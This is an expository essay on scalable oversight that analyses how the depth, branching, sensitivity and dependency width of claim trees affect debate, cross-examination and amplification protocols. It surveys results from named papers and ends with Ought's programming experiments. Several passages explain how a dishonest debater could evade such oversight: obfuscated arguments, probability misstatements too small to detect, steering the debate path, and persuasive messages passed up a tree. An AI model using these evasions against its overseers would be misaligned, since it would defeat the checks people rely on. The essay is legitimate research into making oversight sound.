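# Which structural parameters of AI oversight tasks could stay small

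## What a structural parameter is, and which ones an oversight task has

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks too large or too difficult for the supervisor to check in full. For example, a developer training a model to write large pieces of software or run a research project has to reward good work and penalise bad work, although nobody on its staff can read everything the model produces. The main proposals aim to let a supervisor reach a sound verdict after looking at a small, well-chosen part of the work. Whether this can work depends on the form of the task as well as its length. A reader may be able to check a thousand-page argument one page at a time, or may need most of the earlier pages to understand page 900.

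A structural parameter is a number that describes the form of a task, such as how many levels an argument has or how many earlier results a reader must keep in view. The term belongs to the theory of algorithms. *Parameterized Algorithms*, a survey chapter by Fomin, Lokshtanov and colleagues, has a section on "structural parameterizations". If the number stays small as tasks grow, checking can still take little work. If it grows with the tasks, a method that looks efficient in theory may take too much work in practice. So for any guarantee about oversight, one can ask whether it depends on some number staying small and, if so, whether that assumption is stated.

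### Size and difficulty

Complexity theorists usually measure how hard a problem is by how the running time grows with n, the length of the input. Witteveen (2015), in *Structural Parameterized Complexity*, argues for considering more than length because, in practice, some inputs of a given length come up more often than others, and real data tend to be easy to handle except for some small troublesome part. Inputs of equal size can also differ in ways that matter, and which one counts as larger can depend on what one wants to do with them. As an example, Witteveen (2020), in *Parameterized Analysis of Complexity*, compares two graphs (sets of points, or vertices, with edges joining some of them). The first is made of the corners and edges of a cube, and the second, the Wagner graph, is made by swapping an endpoint of one cube edge with an endpoint of another. Both have 8 vertices and 12 edges.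 However, touching every edge takes only 4 vertices on the cube but 5 on the Wagner graph, while the two vertices farthest apart are 3 steps apart on the cube and only 2 on the Wagner graph.

Parameterized complexity theory deals with this by expressing the running time in terms of n and one or more other numbers, called parameters, as Cygan, Fomin and colleagues (2016) explain in *Parameterized Algorithms*, a standard textbook. Under its central definition, a problem with parameter k is fixed-parameter tractable if some algorithm solves it in time f(k) · n^c, where f can grow arbitrarily fast but c is a constant that does not depend on k.

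The vertex cover problem shows how an algorithm can achieve this. The problem is to decide whether some k vertices touch every edge of a graph. The algorithm picks any edge. At least one of its two ends has to be in the set, so the algorithm tries the first end and, if that fails, the second. Each time, it deletes the chosen vertex with its edges and continues with k − 1. With two choices at each of at most k stages, there are at most 2^k lines of search, and each takes time polynomial in n. The clique problem is to decide whether a graph contains k vertices that are all joined to one another. The obvious method tries every set of k vertices, which takes about n^k steps, and complexity theorists widely believe that no fixed-parameter tractable method exists with k as the parameter.

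When k = 10 and n = 1,000, an algorithm that takes 2^k · n steps needs 1,024,000 of them, which a machine doing a billion steps a second finishes in about a millisecond. An algorithm that takes n^k steps needs 10^30, or about 32 trillion years on the same machine. (Counting each set of ten vertices only once reduces this to about 2.6 × 10^23 steps, which still takes 8 million years.) Doubling n doubles the first running time and multiplies the second by 1,024. Fixed-parameter tractability helps only when k is small, however, because at k = 50 and n = 1,000 even the first algorithm needs about 10^18 steps, or 36 years.

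### Why having some parameter proves little

Niedermeier writes in *Ubiquitous Parameterization* that every area of computer science has problems with "special aspects" that can serve as parameters. The choice of parameter can determine whether a problem is fixed-parameter tractable. The clique problem apparently isn't when k is the size of the clique, but it is when k is the largest number of neighbours that any vertex has, because an algorithm then only has to check the subsets of each vertex's neighbours, and each vertex has at most 2^k of them.

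This freedom allows degenerate choices of parameter. Witteveen points out in the 2015 thesis that the parameter can be the input length itself. Then f(k) can be the running time of any algorithm that solves the problem, however slow, and the definition holds. This works for every decidable problem, meaning every yes-or-no problem that some program always answers correctly after finitely many steps. The 2020 thesis gives an even simpler version, in which the parameter is the number of steps that a given program takes on the input. Witteveen concludes that if parameters must be computable, a problem can be fixed-parameter tractable for some parameter exactly when it is decidable.

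So the claim that some parameter makes a kind of checking easy is almost uninformative by itself. The 2015 thesis reports no successful way to exclude the contrived parameters by requiring natural ones. Each condition Witteveen considered either excluded parameters worth keeping or still allowed contrived ones.

The claim has content only if the parameter is small on the cases people care about and somebody can tell that it is. The second condition is easy to overlook, and treewidth, a measure of how closely a graph resembles a tree, illustrates it. To define treewidth, one sorts the vertices into overlapping groups and arranges the groups as a tree, so that the two ends of every edge share a group and the groups containing any one vertex form a connected part of the tree. The treewidth is one less than the size of the largest group, in the arrangement that makes that size as small as possible.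 A tree has treewidth 1 and the cube graph has treewidth 3. Many hard graph problems become fixed-parameter tractable with treewidth as the parameter. Deciding whether a graph's treewidth is below a given number is itself NP-complete, so nobody knows a fast general algorithm for it. But computing treewidth is fixed-parameter tractable with respect to treewidth, so when the treewidth is small, one can find that out efficiently.

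There is no such algorithm for an argument in ordinary language. The AI under scrutiny may well be best placed to identify the argument's structure, and it also chose how to lay the argument out.

### Judges, claim trees and debate

Every oversight method considered here relies on the verdicts of a judge, which is either a limited human or a trusted weaker system. In the theoretical work, the judge is usually an oracle that answers one simple yes-or-no question at a time.

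When a claim is too hard for the judge to decide directly, someone splits it into sub-claims and keeps splitting those until the judge can decide each piece. The result is a claim tree, with the original claim at the top and the judge's questions as its leaves. Each node above the leaves has a rule for combining the answers below it, for instance that the claim holds if all its sub-claims hold, or if most of them do.

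One way to use such a tree is factored cognition, which splits a hard task among workers who each see only a small part. A worker at a node combines the answers from the nodes below and passes the result up, and no worker needs to understand the whole task. Done literally, this requires work at every node.

Debate is an attempt to avoid that. Two AIs argue for opposite answers before the judge, and their disagreement determines which part of the tree anyone looks at. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a large software change. One AI has written the code and the other reviews it. The reviewer claims that a certain function returns a wrong value on a certain input. The author defends the function by tracing its execution on that input. The reviewer disputes one step of the trace, a call to a library, saying that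 the library does not behave as the author assumes. The author cites the documentation, and the reviewer replies that the production environment runs a different version. The debate has followed a single path from the top of the tree to one leaf, and the judge only has to look up the version.

In a variant called cross-examination, one side writes out its whole computation and the other points to one alleged error. The judge goes straight to that place, so there is no descent.

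### The parameters

The depth of a claim tree, d, is the number of levels between the top claim and the leaves. Its branching, q, is the number of sub-claims a claim splits into, which the debate papers call width. A regular tree has q^d leaves, so it can be very large even when d and q are modest.

Dependency width is the number of earlier results that a checker must keep in mind at once while working through an argument. A derivation in which every line follows from the line before has a dependency width of about one, however long it is. If clause 40 of a three-page contract alters a dozen earlier definitions, the contract's dependency width is at least a dozen. A claim tree tends to hide dependency width, because drawing the tree assumes that the judge can assess each sub-claim separately. The closest graph parameter is treewidth, which also measures how much must stay together when a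 graph is split into parts.

Sensitivity, ρ, measures how easily errors in a few sub-claims can overturn the claim they support. Suppose a claim rests on a majority of 99 published papers, and 66 support it. At least 17 of the 66 would have to be wrong to flip the majority, so if the claim is false, a checker who picks one of the 66 at random has at least about a one in four chance of picking a wrong one. The sensitivity is roughly the inverse of that chance, about 4. If only 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, one wrong paper is enough to flip the majority, and the sensitivity is 50. A claim that needs all of its n sub-claims to hold has sensitivity n. The formal notion is fractional block sensitivity, and arguments with low sensitivity are called stable in the debate literature.

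A contested claim is a sub-claim on which the two sides disagree and which the judge may have to decide. The number of contested claims depends on the debaters as well as the argument. An opponent who disputes everything can increase it at will, unless the rules penalize frivolous disputes.

Proof depth is the length of the longest chain of inferences from a proof's premises to its conclusion. The first example below shows that it can differ greatly from the depth of a claim tree, though the two sound alike.

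### Two trees with about a million leaves

The first example, Tree A, comes from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who use it as the natural way to split up the checking of any long computation. The top claim is that a computation of 2^20 steps (1,048,576) went correctly, which is true if and only if both halves went correctly. Each half splits in the same way, so a claim k levels above the bottom covers 2^k consecutive steps, and after 20 halvings each leaf covers a single step. If every step uses the result of the one before, the proof depth is about a million, while the depth of the tree is 20. To split the computation this way, someone must be able to state where it stands at each midpoint.

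Tree B enlarges an example from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). An AI has done some quantitative social science and has to defend a modelling assumption. The assumption counts as justified if a majority of 99 published papers are correct and support it. In Tree B, each paper counts if a majority of its 99 sources do, and each of those sources counts if a majority of 99 further sources do. The judge can assess these further sources directly. The tree therefore has three levels and 99^3 = 970,299 leaves. At every node, 66 of the 99 papers or sources are on the winning side. Real literatures aren't this regular, but the regularity keeps the arithmetic simple.

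| | Tree A | Tree B |
|---|---|---|
| Depth (d) | 20 | 3 |
| Branching (q) | 2 | 99 |
| Leaves | 1,048,576 | 970,299 |
| A claim holds if | both sub-claims hold | most sub-claims hold |
| Sensitivity at each node (ρ) | 2 | about 4 |
| Proof depth | about a million | 3 |
| Fewest wrong leaves that can overturn a true top claim | 1 | 4,913 |

The trees are within about 8 per cent of each other in size but differ in nearly everything else. One wrong step ruins the computation in Tree A. To overturn the top claim of Tree B, 17 of the supporting papers must fail, each because 17 of its own supporting sources fail, and so on down, which takes 17^3 = 4,913 wrong leaves. Tree A is more fragile even though its sensitivity at a single node is only 2, compared with 4 for Tree B, because Tree A has that sensitivity at each of twenty levels and Tree B has only three levels.

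Tree B is also the more optimistic picture of how evidence works. In its research agenda *Computational Complexity Theory*, the UK's AI Security Institute expects most computations in practice to include at least one step that is not stable. Its example is an AI that first spells out what a question means and then applies several pieces of evidence to it. If the AI gets the meaning wrong, the amount of evidence makes no difference. With one such step at the top of Tree B, a single mistake would have the effect that otherwise takes 4,913. The institute gives no measurements to support its expectation, though it is hard to think of many real projects without such a step.

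### What "small" means, and for whom

Researchers call a parameter small in at least three senses, and a number can be small in one of them and ruinous in another.

It may be constant, meaning that it does not grow with the size of the task. Brown-Cohen and colleagues usually take the branching q to be constant. They need to, because in their protocol one AI assigns probabilities to the other's sub-claims, and their bound on the computation it needs contains the factor 2^(3q). For Tree A, with q = 2, that factor is 64. For Tree B, with q = 99, it is about 2.5 × 10^89. Ninety-nine is as constant as two. (This is a bound on what suffices, and UK AISI lists as an open problem whether one could shave off any of the factors for depth, branching, stability and error, or whether the bound is tight.)

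A parameter may instead be logarithmic, growing by a fixed amount each time the task doubles. The depth of Tree A is logarithmic, so a computation a thousand times longer adds about ten levels, and one a million times longer adds about twenty. This slow growth is excellent when the checker's work is proportional to the depth, but much less helpful when the depth is in an exponent. If a method takes 2^d steps and d is the logarithm of n to base 2, then it takes n steps, which is about as much work as reading everything. Theorists can accept that much work because it is still polynomial in n, but a human judge cannot.

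The judge therefore needs the parameter to be small in absolute terms, meaning that it fits within human working limits, such as the number of verdicts one person can give in a day or the number of results one person can hold in mind. At an assumed rate of one minute per leaf and 2,000 hours a year, a judge would take about eight years to read all of Tree B. Asymptotic results do not settle whether a task fits within such limits, because the answer depends on constants that those results leave unspecified.

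It also matters whose work a parameter measures. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts the bits a judge must read to decide a debate. For a computation written as a circuit of simple logic gates, it shows that cross-examination keeps this number to at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of gates, plus 3. One debater writes down the value of every gate, and the other names a gate whose value does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads the gate's name and three more bits, which are the gate's value and its two inputs. For a circuit of 2^20 gates, the judge reads at most 23 bits, but the first debater has to write out more than a million values and the second has to find the faulty one. The count leaves out the work of both debaters, and the model assumes they have unlimited computing power.

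An honest AI has to produce the argument and know the answers to the sub-claims it puts forward. This can take little work or a great deal under the same rules for the judge. Li and colleagues note that an existing protocol could settle a claim tree with one question to the judge, but that its running time would still be of order q^d, as much as visiting every leaf. In their own protocol, only the sub-claims along the path come up, so a single run asks the honest side for at most 40 answers on Tree A and 297 on Tree B. However, one run has only a limited chance of catching a lie, and the number of runs needed depends on sensitivity and depth.

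The opposing AI has to find the error, and debate has had the most trouble with this step. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. The debater divides the candidate factors into ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. A quick standard test shows both debaters that the number is not prime, so both know that at least one of these claims is false. To identify a false claim, the opponent would have to factor the number, and no known method can do that in a feasible time. An argument like this, known to contain an error that neither side can feasibly locate, is called an obfuscated argument. The tree may be shallow, with modest branching, and the judge still has only one leaf to check, but the opponent cannot work out which leaf that should be. Counting only the judge's questions would miss this difficulty.

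## The view that an honest AI can present its case so that little needs checking

Supporters of debate can accept that most ways of laying out a large argument would confuse the judge, because the honest AI chooses the layout. If a true claim has a hundred possible justifications and only one is readable, the honest AI presents that one. The structural parameters then have to be small only for that justification, and the AI does the work of finding it.

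In the discussion under *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, an online essay by Abram Demski, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah distinguished a strong and a weak version of the factored cognition hypothesis. The strong version holds that a human faced with any question can either answer it directly or find a way to split it up and combine the sub-answers. The weak version holds only that there exists a tree of claims in which a human can verify each leaf, and each higher claim given the answers below it. Debate needs only the weak version, plus debaters powerful enough to find the tree. The results in this line of work therefore require little of the judge and differ mostly in how much they require of the AIs.

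### How a short debate can settle a long argument

The founding paper is *AI safety via debate* by Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018). Its central claim is that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they regard this as an empirical question whose answer could vary by setting.

In their example, two agents debate where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. They don't compare beaches or average temperatures, and an agent that switches its proposal to Hawaii loses. The debate stays short because, like the code review described earlier, it follows a single path through the tree of possible arguments. If both agents are strong, the outcome of that path is evidence about the whole tree, much as an amateur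 can tell which of two Go professionals is better by watching them play one game.

To test how far this could go in principle, Irving and colleagues replace the human with a program that runs in polynomial time, which means its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. On its own, such a program can solve the problems in the class P. If one AI, Alice, can first give it a piece of evidence x, the class grows to NP, where a claim is true if some x passes the program's check. If a second AI, Bob, can then reply, Alice needs an x that survives every possible reply y. Each further round adds another "there is a move" or "for every move" to the condition. With polynomially many rounds, the class is PSPACE, which contains every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. The proof is short because a textbook theorem shows that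 every PSPACE problem can be written as an alternating condition of this kind. Alice chooses the "there is" moves, Bob chooses the "for every" moves, and Alice has a winning strategy exactly when the condition is true.

A modest number of rounds can settle a computation of exponential length by repeated halving, as in Tree A. Suppose a computation takes 2^100 steps, or about 10^30. Alice states what the memory contains at the end and at the midpoint. If the end state is wrong, at least one half contains an error, and Bob says which. Alice then gives the memory at the midpoint of that half. After 100 rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can run. The memory has to stay small, because Alice must write out its contents each round.

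The debaters' work can grow much faster than the judge's. One of the paper's examples is counting the primes below 2^n. Alice gives the total and the count for the lower half, Bob says which half she has got wrong, and they continue until one number is left for the judge to test. At n = 100 this takes 100 rounds. The best algorithm the paper cites needs roughly 2^(n/2) steps for a single count, which is about 10^15 steps, or 13 days at a billion steps a second. At n = 200 the judge has only twice as many rounds to follow, but a single count takes the debaters about 40 trillion years at the same speed. The theorem doesn't account for this because it assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call the complexity results analogies and don't expect machine learning to reach all of PSPACE.

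They also ran one small experiment on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a classifier that saw only a few pixels of each image, and two agents arguing for different digits chose which pixels to reveal. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent with six pixels, and from 48.2 to 85.2 per cent with four. In the baseline, the pixels were picked at random, so some of the gain may come from having any competent agent choose them, with or without an opponent.

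### Reading 33 bits out of a billion

A polynomial-time judge may still have to read a great deal. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no function as the smallest number of bits that a judge must inspect, from the input and the transcript together, to reach the right verdict whatever the dishonest side does. They prove two upper bounds on this quantity for functions computed by circuits of two-input gates.

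Under the first bound, the judge reads at most one more bit than the circuit's depth. Suppose a circuit's levels alternate between AND gates and OR gates, with an AND gate at the top, and Alice claims that the output is 0. An AND gate outputs 0 only if at least one of its inputs is 0, so Alice points to an input that she says is 0. That input comes from an OR gate. If Bob thinks the OR gate outputs 1, he points to an input that he says is 1. They take turns moving down the circuit until they reach a bit of the original input. If Alice's claim is true, she can always choose a 0, and every input Bob can choose is also 0, so the path ends at a 0. If her claim is false, Bob can make the path end at a 1 in the same way. The judge reads one bit per level to follow the path, then the input bit at its end.

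The second bound is the one from cross-examination, the base-2 logarithm of the number of gates plus 3. Suppose Alice again claims that the output is 0. If she is right and has written down the gate values honestly, Bob has no error to point to. If she is wrong, Bob can point to an error, because either she has given the output gate the value 1, which contradicts her claim, or the value she lists for some gate doesn't follow from its inputs.

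The two methods behave very differently on circuits of about 2^30 gates, depending on the circuit's shape.

| | Balanced circuit, 30 levels deep | Single chain, 2^30 levels deep |
|---|---|---|
| Walking down: bits the judge reads | 31 | 1,073,741,825 |
| Walking down: bits the debaters write | 30 | 1,073,741,824 |
| Cross-examination: bits the judge reads | 33 | 33 |
| Cross-examination: values Alice writes | about 1.07 billion | about 1.07 billion |

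Cross-examination removes the judge's dependence on depth but requires a transcript as long as the computation. If each entry is one bit, the transcript takes up 134 megabytes, which is not a problem. But if each entry is a step of reasoning in words, and the AI writes a hundred steps a second, writing the transcript would take 124 days.

The paper's main theorem goes beyond single circuits by applying cross-examination to the judge's own work. In any debate with a polynomial-time judge, Alice writes out every step the judge's checking procedure would take, and Bob points to an alleged mistake. The judge then needs to read only a number of bits proportional to log n. This works for every problem in PSPACE and for the slightly larger class PSPACE/poly, which allows the judge some fixed advice for each input length. The saving is close to the best possible. When the answer depends on all n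 input bits, the judge has to read at least log n bits, because reading ℓ bits one after another can reach at most about 2^ℓ different places. Letting the judge choose places at random lowers this minimum by at most 3 bits.

According to the paper, an input of a million bits requires at least around 20 queries, whatever the complexity of the problem. The upper bound is also small, but it depends on the size of the judge's checking procedure. It is 43 bits if the procedure has n² gates and 63 if it has n³.

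The assumptions are more of a worry. Both debaters have unlimited computing power, and the definition doesn't limit the length of the transcript. The paper shows that 2^ℓ rounds are enough if the judge reads ℓ bits, but for 33 bits that is 8.6 billion rounds. The theorem also needs the judge to be a known circuit, so that Alice can write out its workings. Humans aren't known circuits, and for this purpose large language models aren't either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list opaque judges, questions about human values and debaters with limited computing power as open problems.

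### One disputed step

In an earlier paper, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) had already dropped the assumption that the honest debater has unlimited computing power. They require the honest side to win with little more work than solving the problem takes, about T log T for a computation of T steps, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. They have in mind tasks such as drafting a contract or a law, where every passage has to be right and a misplaced comma has cost companies and governments millions. Having experts read the whole text would make each training example very expensive.

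Their model treats human judgement as a black box that answers yes or no. Complexity theorists have shown that a weak verifier can check the claims of a single powerful prover, but those results fail when the computation can consult a black box. Competition between two provers, as in debate, makes efficient checking possible again. *How to Avoid Debate*, a 2026 paper, points out that debate assumes two equally able AIs, one of them truthful, and develops single-prover methods for computations with such a black box.

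If people always give the same answer to the same question, the protocol is plain cross-examination. The first AI writes out its computation, including its predictions of what a human would say, and the judge checks the disputed step with at most one question to a human, however large T is. On Tree A, one question replaces about a million.

The theorem also covers cases where the AI devises its own solution. The AI writes a plan with a step-by-step justification, and the debate is about whether that justification holds. The AI can choose its own approach because the theorem requires only that some justification exists that people could have verified by checking all of it.

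During training, the debaters predict human answers, so only the judge's questions take up human time. Once the system is in use, no humans take part. Users accept the first AI's output unless the second objects.

### Whether "constant" means small

The paper's main result allows for the fact that raters often disagree. At every step the first AI, A, states the probability that a rater would say yes. A and its opponent, B, then each supply a random number between 0 and 1. The fractional part of the sum determines which answer the computation continues with, so neither AI can steer the choice. B may stop at any step and accuse A of misstating the probability. The judge then puts that question to many raters and compares the share who say yes with the probability A stated.

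For instance, a researcher asks the AI to review the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn, and to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. A excludes a study and states that three quarters of raters would find a clear flaw in it. If B objects and close to three quarters of the raters do find one, A wins.

A could still misstate each probability by an amount too small to detect, such as 1/T, and over T steps these errors could add up to a different conclusion. The theorem therefore also requires the computation to be K-Lipschitz, meaning that if every answer probability moves by at most ε, the probability of the final verdict moves by less than Kε. The number of human judgements is then proportional to K², whatever the length of the computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard constant K as the most interesting case.

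The published protocol sets d to 150K, rounded up, and has the judge collect 192 · d² · ln 100 answers. For K = 1, d is 150 and the judge collects 19.9 million answers, all to the same question. At a minute each and 2,000 hours a year, they would take one person 166 years, compared with about eight years for reading every leaf of Tree B. The judge needs this many answers because A's figure has to match the raters' share to within 1/(4d), which is one part in 600. In the caffeine example, A wins only if between 74.83 and 75.17 per cent of raters find a flaw.

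The proof uses more answers than necessary. Hoeffding's inequality, a sharper standard bound, gives the same assurance with 3.3 million. *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, by the same authors, verifies the protocol's correctness in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Its constants differ from the printed ones, and the paper advises readers to trust the Lean constants if in doubt. Choosing a task with a smaller K can't reduce the number of answers much. When K is just above a third, the printed formula still requires 2.3 million. If K were a third or less, no change in the raters' answers could turn an accepted claim into a rejected one, so there would be little point in asking them.

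Real tasks are likely to have a larger K. In Tree B, if a third of raters changed their minds about each supporting source, the majorities would almost certainly flip all the way up the tree. So K is at least about 3, and the formula gives 179 million answers. K is much larger in Tree A. A claim that depends on a million steps all being right has a K of about a million once raters have even a small chance of error at each step, and the formula then gives about 2 × 10^19 answers. The paper says that the theorem saves work only when K is well below the square root of T, and for Tree A that square root is 1,024. If raters mostly agree, putting every step to many of them and taking the majority could reduce K. The honest AI would then have to write out a much longer computation.

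A single run is also only guaranteed to reach the right verdict with probability 3/5. Reaching 99 per cent by majority vote takes about 130 runs, any of which may end in a full round of questions to raters. When K = 1, the honest AI must itself predict the raters' share to within one part in 1,200 at every step. The paper acknowledges that its model may overestimate how well AI systems can simulate human judgement, and it leaves open what happens if the raters are systematically wrong about some questions.

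A developer could ask twenty raters and accept a cruder test. That might work well, but the theorem wouldn't show that it does. The theorem's statement is unusually explicit about what the guarantee depends on, since it includes K. However, the constant in front of K² makes the guarantee impractical, and readers have to look in the protocol to find that constant.

### When the honest side has too much to write

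These 2023 theorems all assume that the honest AI can write out a complete argument in steps that a human could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a later post on the same line of research, considers the objection that some AI reasoning may have no such form. It answers with the extended Church–Turing thesis, the hypothesis that an ordinary computer can simulate any physical computation with only a polynomial slowdown. Human judgement and the AI's reasoning are both computations, so if the hypothesis holds, a human-checkable version of the AI's reasoning always exists, and its length is at most polynomial in the length of the original.

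An "at most polynomial" increase can be very large, as the post goes on to say. During training, a language model may have learned a fast rule of thumb whose full justification to a human is about as long as the training data. Suppose an AI reaches an answer in 2^20 steps and the human-checkable version takes the square of that, 2^40 or 1.1 trillion steps. If each step counts as one gate, the bound on what the judge reads under cross-examination rises from 23 bits to 43. At a hundred steps a second, the honest AI's writing time rises from about three hours to nearly 350 years.

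The obvious remedy is to expand only what the debaters dispute. A writes the short version, B points to one step, A expands that step into pieces a human can check, and B points to one of those. If the short version has 2^20 steps and each expands into another 2^20, A writes about 2 million steps instead of the 1.1 trillion in the full version.

For this to work, B has to know which of A's short steps is wrong. In the 2023 theorems B could always find out, because a human could judge each step and both debaters could predict the answer. B may not be able to find out when only an AI can take the steps. If A produces an obfuscated argument, B has to expand everything, which eliminates the saving. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate to avoid this. According to their 2023 paper, debaters with unlimited computation can deal with arguments far too long to write out, but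 a liar can then easily produce an argument that an honest opponent would need exponential time to refute. Debaters with limited computation avoid this only when the whole human-checkable argument is short enough to write out.

### One good objection instead of a full decomposition

Demski's essay is an attempt to do without the complete tree. It starts from a conjecture by Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, that if an outcome is terrible by our standards, someone could explain to us why. Demski calls an explanation that rules out a proposal a "defeater" and adds the assumption that bad defeaters have defeaters too. If this is right, a critic of a bad proposal needs just one decisive objection. The judge considers each contribution on its merits in turn and never has to trust a claim about a vast computation. The chain of objections and counter-objections then has to stay short.

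Demski also changes the scoring. A player gains 1 point for an objection that seems decisive to the judge, and the player whose argument it defeats loses 2. A dishonest objection gains 1 point and then loses 2 if the opponent refutes it, so it raises the player's expected score only if the chance of refutation is below one half. If the loss were also 1 point, a dishonest objection would at worst net zero, and a losing player would have good reason to keep objecting in the hope of having the last word.

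Shah's main objection in the discussion under the essay was that the scheme also needs good arguments to have, at least sometimes, no defeater that convinces the judge. If a clever enough opponent can find a persuasive reply to anything, honest and dishonest play look the same within the game, and no scoring rule can distinguish them. Demski thought it quite likely that everything does have a persuasive reply, but hoped that honest replies would be easier to find during training. He eventually conceded that the advantage he had claimed for his scoring depended on "pretty weird assumptions", and Shah conceded that those assumptions don't imply the weak factored cognition hypothesis. What remains is a separate and more modest case for debate, that it can catch bad arguments that would have fooled the judge, without the claim that it can reach all of PSPACE.

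Demski also raised a problem for the standard version. Suppose the honest player argues that 2 + 2 = 4 and breaks the sum into simpler ones. The opponent ignores this and argues that 2 + 2 = 5, because 2 + 3 = 6 and 3 is one more than 2. Asked to defend 2 + 3 = 6, the opponent cites 2 + 4 = 7, and so on. Each inference is valid given the next claim, and the chain never reaches anything the judge can look up. The honest side's tree might be only two levels deep, but that doesn't help if the debate follows the opponent's tree. Shah proposed making each side dispute specific claims in the other's argument, or exploring both arguments in parallel, which takes twice the work.

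Shah argued that, with unlimited time, an honest first player always wins if a finite tree exists, because every challenge brings the debate one level closer to a leaf. Real debates have to stop after some number of rounds, N, so the hypothesis must be that every question has a verifiable tree of depth at most N. Shah called that version "presumably not true".

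## The view that hard intellectual work does not split into small pieces

Some critics go further than Shah and think that much hard work can't be usefully split, or that nobody could find a way to split it. Their main target is Paul Christiano's amplification proposal, which is related to debate. It begins with an AI that imitates a person working for a short time, such as a day. Many copies of this AI work on a problem together, passing sub-questions to one another. Developers then train a new AI to imitate the whole team, and repeat the process with that AI. The ideal version is an enormous tree of people, each of whom thinks briefly and delegates the rest.

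### What companies have already tried

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues that firms have had centuries to divide intellectual work into small, self-contained pieces and have mostly failed. Any firm that could divide legal or design work this way would profit from it, as firms have with production lines. In one of his examples, a business owner who knows what a deal should achieve drafts a contract with a lawyer who knows the law. Wentworth expects that one person with both kinds of knowledge would usually write a much better contract. He says he has seen the same advantage in product designers who can also code.

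Supporters of amplification reply that copies of one worker would share a goal, while employees have their own interests. Wentworth answers that he has worked in start-ups of about twenty people where almost everyone wanted the company to succeed, and coordination was still hard. An engineer in the same discussion gave a plausible reason, based on a ten-person team that was designing a device. The members constantly had to explain things to one another, because the best solution to a problem with a laser might be a different algorithm. The engineer thought that using a hundred people with a tenth of the time each would have wrecked the project.

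These examples show only that some work splits badly. Wentworth accepts that other work splits well, and he is more hopeful about mathematics than about anything that touches the real world. But a recursive scheme has to split every sub-problem it meets, so one sub-problem that people can't divide without losing a crucial consideration may spoil the result. Tree A contains 1,048,575 splits and Tree B contains 9,901. If each split had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of omitting something essential, the chance that every split was sound would be 37 per cent for Tree B and about 3 × 10^-46 for Tree A.

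Both figures are too pessimistic for these trees. All the splits in Tree A are of the same kind, so if halving the computation works once, it should work everywhere. In Tree B, a bad split below the top removes one supporting paper or source out of 66, which leaves the majority intact. The objection is strongest when the splits are all different and every part is necessary, as in the engineer's device. Following a single path, as debate does, doesn't help much, because a dishonest opponent can steer the path to the claim that won't split.

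Wentworth also expects larger trees to be less trustworthy. A worker far down the tree might ignore its question and send up an urgent message for whoever asked the original question. If the message is persuasive, the workers above will pass it on, whether or not it is true. In a huge tree, the messages that reach the top may then be the most persuasive, even if every worker is honest.

### Workers who last a day

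Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, challenged Christiano to explain how short-lived workers could reach an idea that none of them has time to understand. His example is Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that uses second-derivative information. He asked how any number of workers could invent the method if each starts the day knowing only arithmetic, can learn algebra by the evening, and then stops. Yudkowsky chose this example because he knows of no everyday metaphor that would explain the method well enough for someone to use it in an engineering design.

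One possible answer is that the workers follow simple rules that together carry out a clever computation. Yudkowsky accepts that this could produce the invention, but he thinks it would defeat the purpose. Good people who each perform one step of a program they don't understand can't tell whether the program does good or harm, so their good intentions don't affect the result. This would be a problem for oversight even if the work split perfectly.

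Christiano agreed that a system of trustworthy parts isn't automatically trustworthy. He planned to combine the parts without introducing harmful optimization. On capability, he thought even people with little time would eventually converge on good enough answers. He saw this as a disagreement about whether intellectual work can be split into small pieces, and hoped to settle it with experiments on simple tasks.

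### Depth, context and existence

The critics make several claims that are easy to confuse. One is that the tree's depth, d, must be large. If a worker can get only from arithmetic to algebra in a day, reaching modern optimization takes many layers of workers. If this were the only difficulty, adding layers would solve it, but would also add work and opportunities for error.

The engineer's complaint is about dependency width. Extra layers don't help a worker who has to know about the laser, the algorithm and the customer's requirements at once, because dividing the work further creates more places where somebody lacks a relevant fact.

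If no decomposition exists, there is no tree whose parameters could be measured. Taken literally, the claim that none exists is false for anything a computer can do, because Tree A splits any long computation into single steps. But checking those steps establishes only that the program ran correctly, and a judge may want to know whether the design it produced is safe. The claim is more plausible if it means that no tree has pieces that a human can judge true or false and that together answer the question the human cares about.

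A weaker version of this view is that a good way to split the work into a tree of small pieces exists, but finding it is as hard as finding the answer. This is a serious problem for amplification, where the workers have to find the tree themselves, but less so for debate, where the honest AI supplies it.

### Programming in ten-minute turns

Ought, a research organisation that studied factored cognition, tested short-lived workers between September and November 2018. It used problems from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that require both mathematical insight and a working program. In a simple one, the task is to find how many ways 100 can be written as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first player had ten minutes to make notes in a shared document and write some code. A second player, who had seen none of the earlier work, then took over the notes and code for ten minutes.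 New players kept taking over in this way until one got the right answer, which the website could confirm. Ought estimated that one of its players working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes to solve a problem.

The 103 programmers who volunteered put in 48 hours of work, started 40 problems and solved four. On one called Prize Strings, the players quickly built on each other's work and had the answer after three attempts. On another, 13 attempts produced an answer that was wrong by about one part in a hundred million. The longest chain had 41 players. One faulty line of code was still there at the end, and Ought thought the program had become too large for anyone to find the fault in ten minutes.

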